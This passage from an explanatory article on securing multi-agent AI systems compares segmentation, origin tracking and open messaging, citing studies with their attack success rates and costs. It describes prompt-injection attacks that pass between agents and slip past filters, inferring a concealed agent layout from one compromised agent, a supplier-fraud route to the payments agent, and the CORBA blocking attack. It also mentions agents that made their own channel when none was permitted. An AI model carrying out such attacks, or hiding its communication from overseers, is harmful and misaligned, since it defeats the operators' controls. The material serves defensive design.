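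Such an attack needs no forbidden link, and filters that inspect each message separately have little to detect. Arif and colleagues tested five filters. All five detected far fewer attacks after the researchers optimised the two parts, and the smaller filters caught almost none.

They also tested two controls that resemble parts of segmentation. With agents running on GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded in 73% of attempts without a defence, in 62% when each agent could use only approved tools, and in 58% when each agent received only the minimum input for its task. If each figure comes from 50 attempts, as in the study's main runs, these differences could be due to chance.

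The test may also understate what the controls can do. An attack counted as successful when the compromised agent printed a particular marker, so a tool restriction could have prevented real damage without lowering the count. The simulated routing mattered more. The attack succeeded in 22% of attempts when the phrase had no influence on where the request went, and in 51% and then 73% as that influence grew. An operator can weaken this influence by assigning tasks through fixed rules rather than by the wording of each request.

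Permitted links can also reveal how the system is connected. The attack by Liang and colleagues depended on this knowledge, which they obtained by asking the agents. An operator could block such questions with a keyword filter, but *Web Weaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who controls any one agent can infer a concealed layout without asking for the others' names. Its method was about 60% more accurate than earlier ones when the system had active defences.

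It assumes that the attacker knows which agents take part and has conversations from a similar system to learn from. That fits a partner company or a former employee better than a stranger who sends an invoice. Hiding the layout may therefore slow down some attackers, but a segment shouldn't depend on it, because a closed link stays closed even if the attacker knows the whole layout.

### Tracking where data came from

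A network rule depends on who sends a message, and a message format limits what the message looks like, but neither accounts for where the information in it came from. Rules based on origin require the system to label data when it enters, keep the label when agents copy or combine the data, and check the label before an action takes effect.

Suppose the office's records agent is allowed to update the supplier register. A thief posing as a supplier e-mails a new bank account number. The e-mail agent reports the change, the case agent passes it on, and the records agent saves it. Later, the payments agent receives a valid request, looks up the account as it should, and pays the thief. Every message used a permitted link, and the account number never passed through the gateway in front of the payments agent.

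With origin rules, the account number would keep the label "supplier e-mail" when it entered the register. The bank's interface would accept only accounts labelled "confirmed by staff", so the transfer would fail until someone phoned the supplier.

CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, control the flow of information in this general way. Zhan and colleagues say such controls work inside a single agent and don't monitor what other agents do with its output. Arif and colleagues recommend tracking the origin of information across agents for the same reason. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* adds that the danger often comes from a sequence in which an agent saves contaminated text and a later session reads it. Ordinary permissions allow both steps and can't forbid the combination.

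Labels can spread until they no longer distinguish anything, because a language model mixes everything it reads and software often can't tell which input shaped a particular sentence. Unless an agent declares what it used, Airlock assumes that it used everything it received. A case agent that reads all incoming mail would soon put the "supplier e-mail" label on everything it writes.

Segmentation reduces this problem by limiting what each agent reads. Origin rules catch some of what the permitted links let through, which is a good reason to use both.

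### What segmentation costs

#### Cooperation and error correction

The most serious objection to segmentation is that agents do better when they work together. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) explains that communication can improve reasoning by giving an agent evidence it didn't find itself. Good advice also helped the agents in the earlier test of advisers.

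But more communication doesn't reliably produce better answers. The same paper cites findings that debate between agents doesn't consistently beat simple voting, in which agents answer without exchanging messages. It also warns that agents in a denser network send more messages unless the experimenter fixes the number, so a denser network may do better because it uses more computing rather than because of how its agents are connected.

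In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) directly compared sparse and dense connections between agents. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, played six games for 20 rounds each. Each link let one agent see another's past moves, but the agents sent no messages. The number of links ranged from none to all 90 possible links.

In three games, each agent's incentives broadly matched the group's interests, and more links tended to improve the group's result or leave it unchanged. In the other three, agents could gain by free-riding or by crowding into the same place, and more links tended to worsen the result. In a game where agents contributed to a common fund, the group did best when no agent could see the others' moves.

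Ilami and Heydari then fixed the number of links at 40 and changed only the layout. The layout hardly mattered in the first three games. In the others, the worst layout was two clusters joined by a bridge, which looks a lot like segmentation. Bad habits took hold within a cluster because its members mostly copied each other.

The office's agents share a goal, so the first three games are the better comparison, and they suggest that a sensible division need not reduce performance much. The result still matters to anyone who segments agents with competing interests, such as buyers and sellers. However, it comes from one small model with no attacker, and links that show past moves may work differently from links that carry arguments.

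Segmentation can also weaken checks that look independent. In the office, the tax and fraud agents learn about an invoice only from the case agent. If its summary is false, both may approve the payment, and their agreement is little better evidence than a single opinion. *SoK* notes more generally that a group may agree strongly even when its evidence is compromised or comes from a common source. The fraud agent could avoid this with a read-only link to the original invoice, but that would expose it to the supplier's text.

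#### Delay and computing

Checks usually take little time compared with a model's response. *ESAA* (2026), a design in which agents can't write directly and software checks each proposed change, estimates 200 to 500 extra tokens per call and less than a second per recorded event. These are its developers' own figures from two case studies.

Zhan and colleagues found a larger difference on very short tasks. Handing over a task took 165 to 836 milliseconds with Airlock and 7 to 50 with an ordinary agent protocol. Over whole workflows, in which agents did real computation, the total time was at most 8.5% longer or shorter than with the ordinary protocol. At 836 milliseconds each, three handovers take about 2.5 seconds, which is trivial when processing an invoice but annoying in a spoken conversation.

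Defences that use a model to read messages vary widely in how many tokens they add. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, INFA-Guard increased the tokens the agents read by 7% and the tokens they wrote by 9%. Inspector, a reviewer that corrects messages between agents, increased them by 227% and 75% respectively.

#### Keeping the rules up to date

A thirteenth agent in the office might need only two links, but the script has to test 24 new pairs of sender and receiver. Someone also has to decide which two links to open, and close them when the work changes. If the list is too strict, employees will look for ways around it. If they add links whenever something fails and never remove any, the office slowly returns to open messaging.

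There is little evidence on how quickly this happens. *SoK* notes that many studies keep the agents, their roles and their connections fixed, so systems in which agents join, leave and change roles have received less attention.

#### Overloaded gateways and single points of failure

A gateway slows down sharply as it approaches its limit. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and processing times, a message spends on average

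1 / (capacity − arrivals)

seconds at the gateway. If the gateway can handle 10 messages a second, the average is 0.2 seconds when 5 arrive per second, 1 second when 9 arrive, and 10 seconds when 9.9 arrive. An operator who measured the delay on a quiet day would get little warning.

Zhan and colleagues had this problem with Airlock, which collects its records in one central program. In a stress test with 63 sites, the records arrived 52 to 91 seconds late, and only one of 22 runs was free of harmful actions after the alert. Airlock did detect that its information was incomplete. In those runs, it never reported an incident as contained or released blocked work too early. Zhan and colleagues suggest dividing the collection among several programs.

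Attackers can try to cause this kind of failure. Jing and colleagues describe CORBA, an attack in which a malicious pattern passes from agent to agent and blocks useful coordination. If all payments go through one gateway, an attacker needs to block only that gateway to stop them.

A gateway can also break. If it works 99.5% of the time, the office can't make payments for about 44 hours a year. Two gateways that fail independently would both be down for about 13 minutes a year, but a faulty rule installed on both would stop them together. The operator also has to decide whether messages can bypass a failed gateway. Allowing this gives an attacker a reason to crash the gateway, so the payments link should block messages until the gateway is working again. A link that only updates a calendar could reasonably stay open.

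### The case for open messaging

A designer can't foresee every useful conversation between agents. The calendar agent may notice that a supplier has cancelled three calls in a row, which could help the fraud agent, but default deny prevents it from passing this on. In an open network, honest agents can also outvote a dishonest one. If agents lack a permitted channel, some may make their own, as OpenAI's agents did in its package store. A monitored open channel might be safer than a hidden one.

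Zhan and colleagues' results strengthen this case considerably. If software records what every agent reads and can block the consequences of a bad message, the operator may not need to decide in advance which agents can message each other. In the main tests, Airlock's selective mode prevented every harmful action after the alert and kept a median of 100% of the healthy work. Fixed segments hinder work every day, while this approach interrupts it only after something has gone wrong.

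It also does nothing until something raises an alert. In the smart home, seven wrong lamp commands went out first. Someone can switch a lamp off again, but the office may never recover seven bank transfers. Messaging can therefore be more open where mistakes are easy to undo and alerts are likely to come in time:

| Level of risk | Example | Suitable messaging |
|---|---|---|
| Low: public information and no outside actions | Agents that suggest names for a product | Open, with a limit on the number of messages |
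| Medium: private data, or actions that staff can undo | The office's four analysis agents | Open within the segment, with listed links to other segments and a record of what each agent reads |
| High: payments, running code or access to credentials | The dispatcher and the payments agent | Listed links only, with fixed message formats and origin rules |

This would relax the office's rule that its three analysis specialists communicate only through the case agent. Letting them talk to each other directly would add six links inside the segment but none to the payments agent. The fraud agent could then question the tax agent without relying on the case agent's summary.

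A company can also compare costs. Let p be the yearly probability that an agent is compromised, L the loss this would cause without segmentation, r the share of the loss that segmentation prevents, and C its yearly cost. Segmentation pays for itself if

p × r × L > C

With p = 5%, r = 50% and C = €10,000, the possible loss has to exceed €400,000. A loss that large is plausible for a system that makes bank transfers but not for one that suggests product names. The experiments don't establish a general value for r, so a company should also try a low estimate. At r = 10%, the threshold rises to €2 million.

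A group's level of risk depends on everything it can reach, not on the job it was built for. If someone lets the naming agents e-mail their suggestions to customers, those agents can act on the outside world and no longer belong in the first row.
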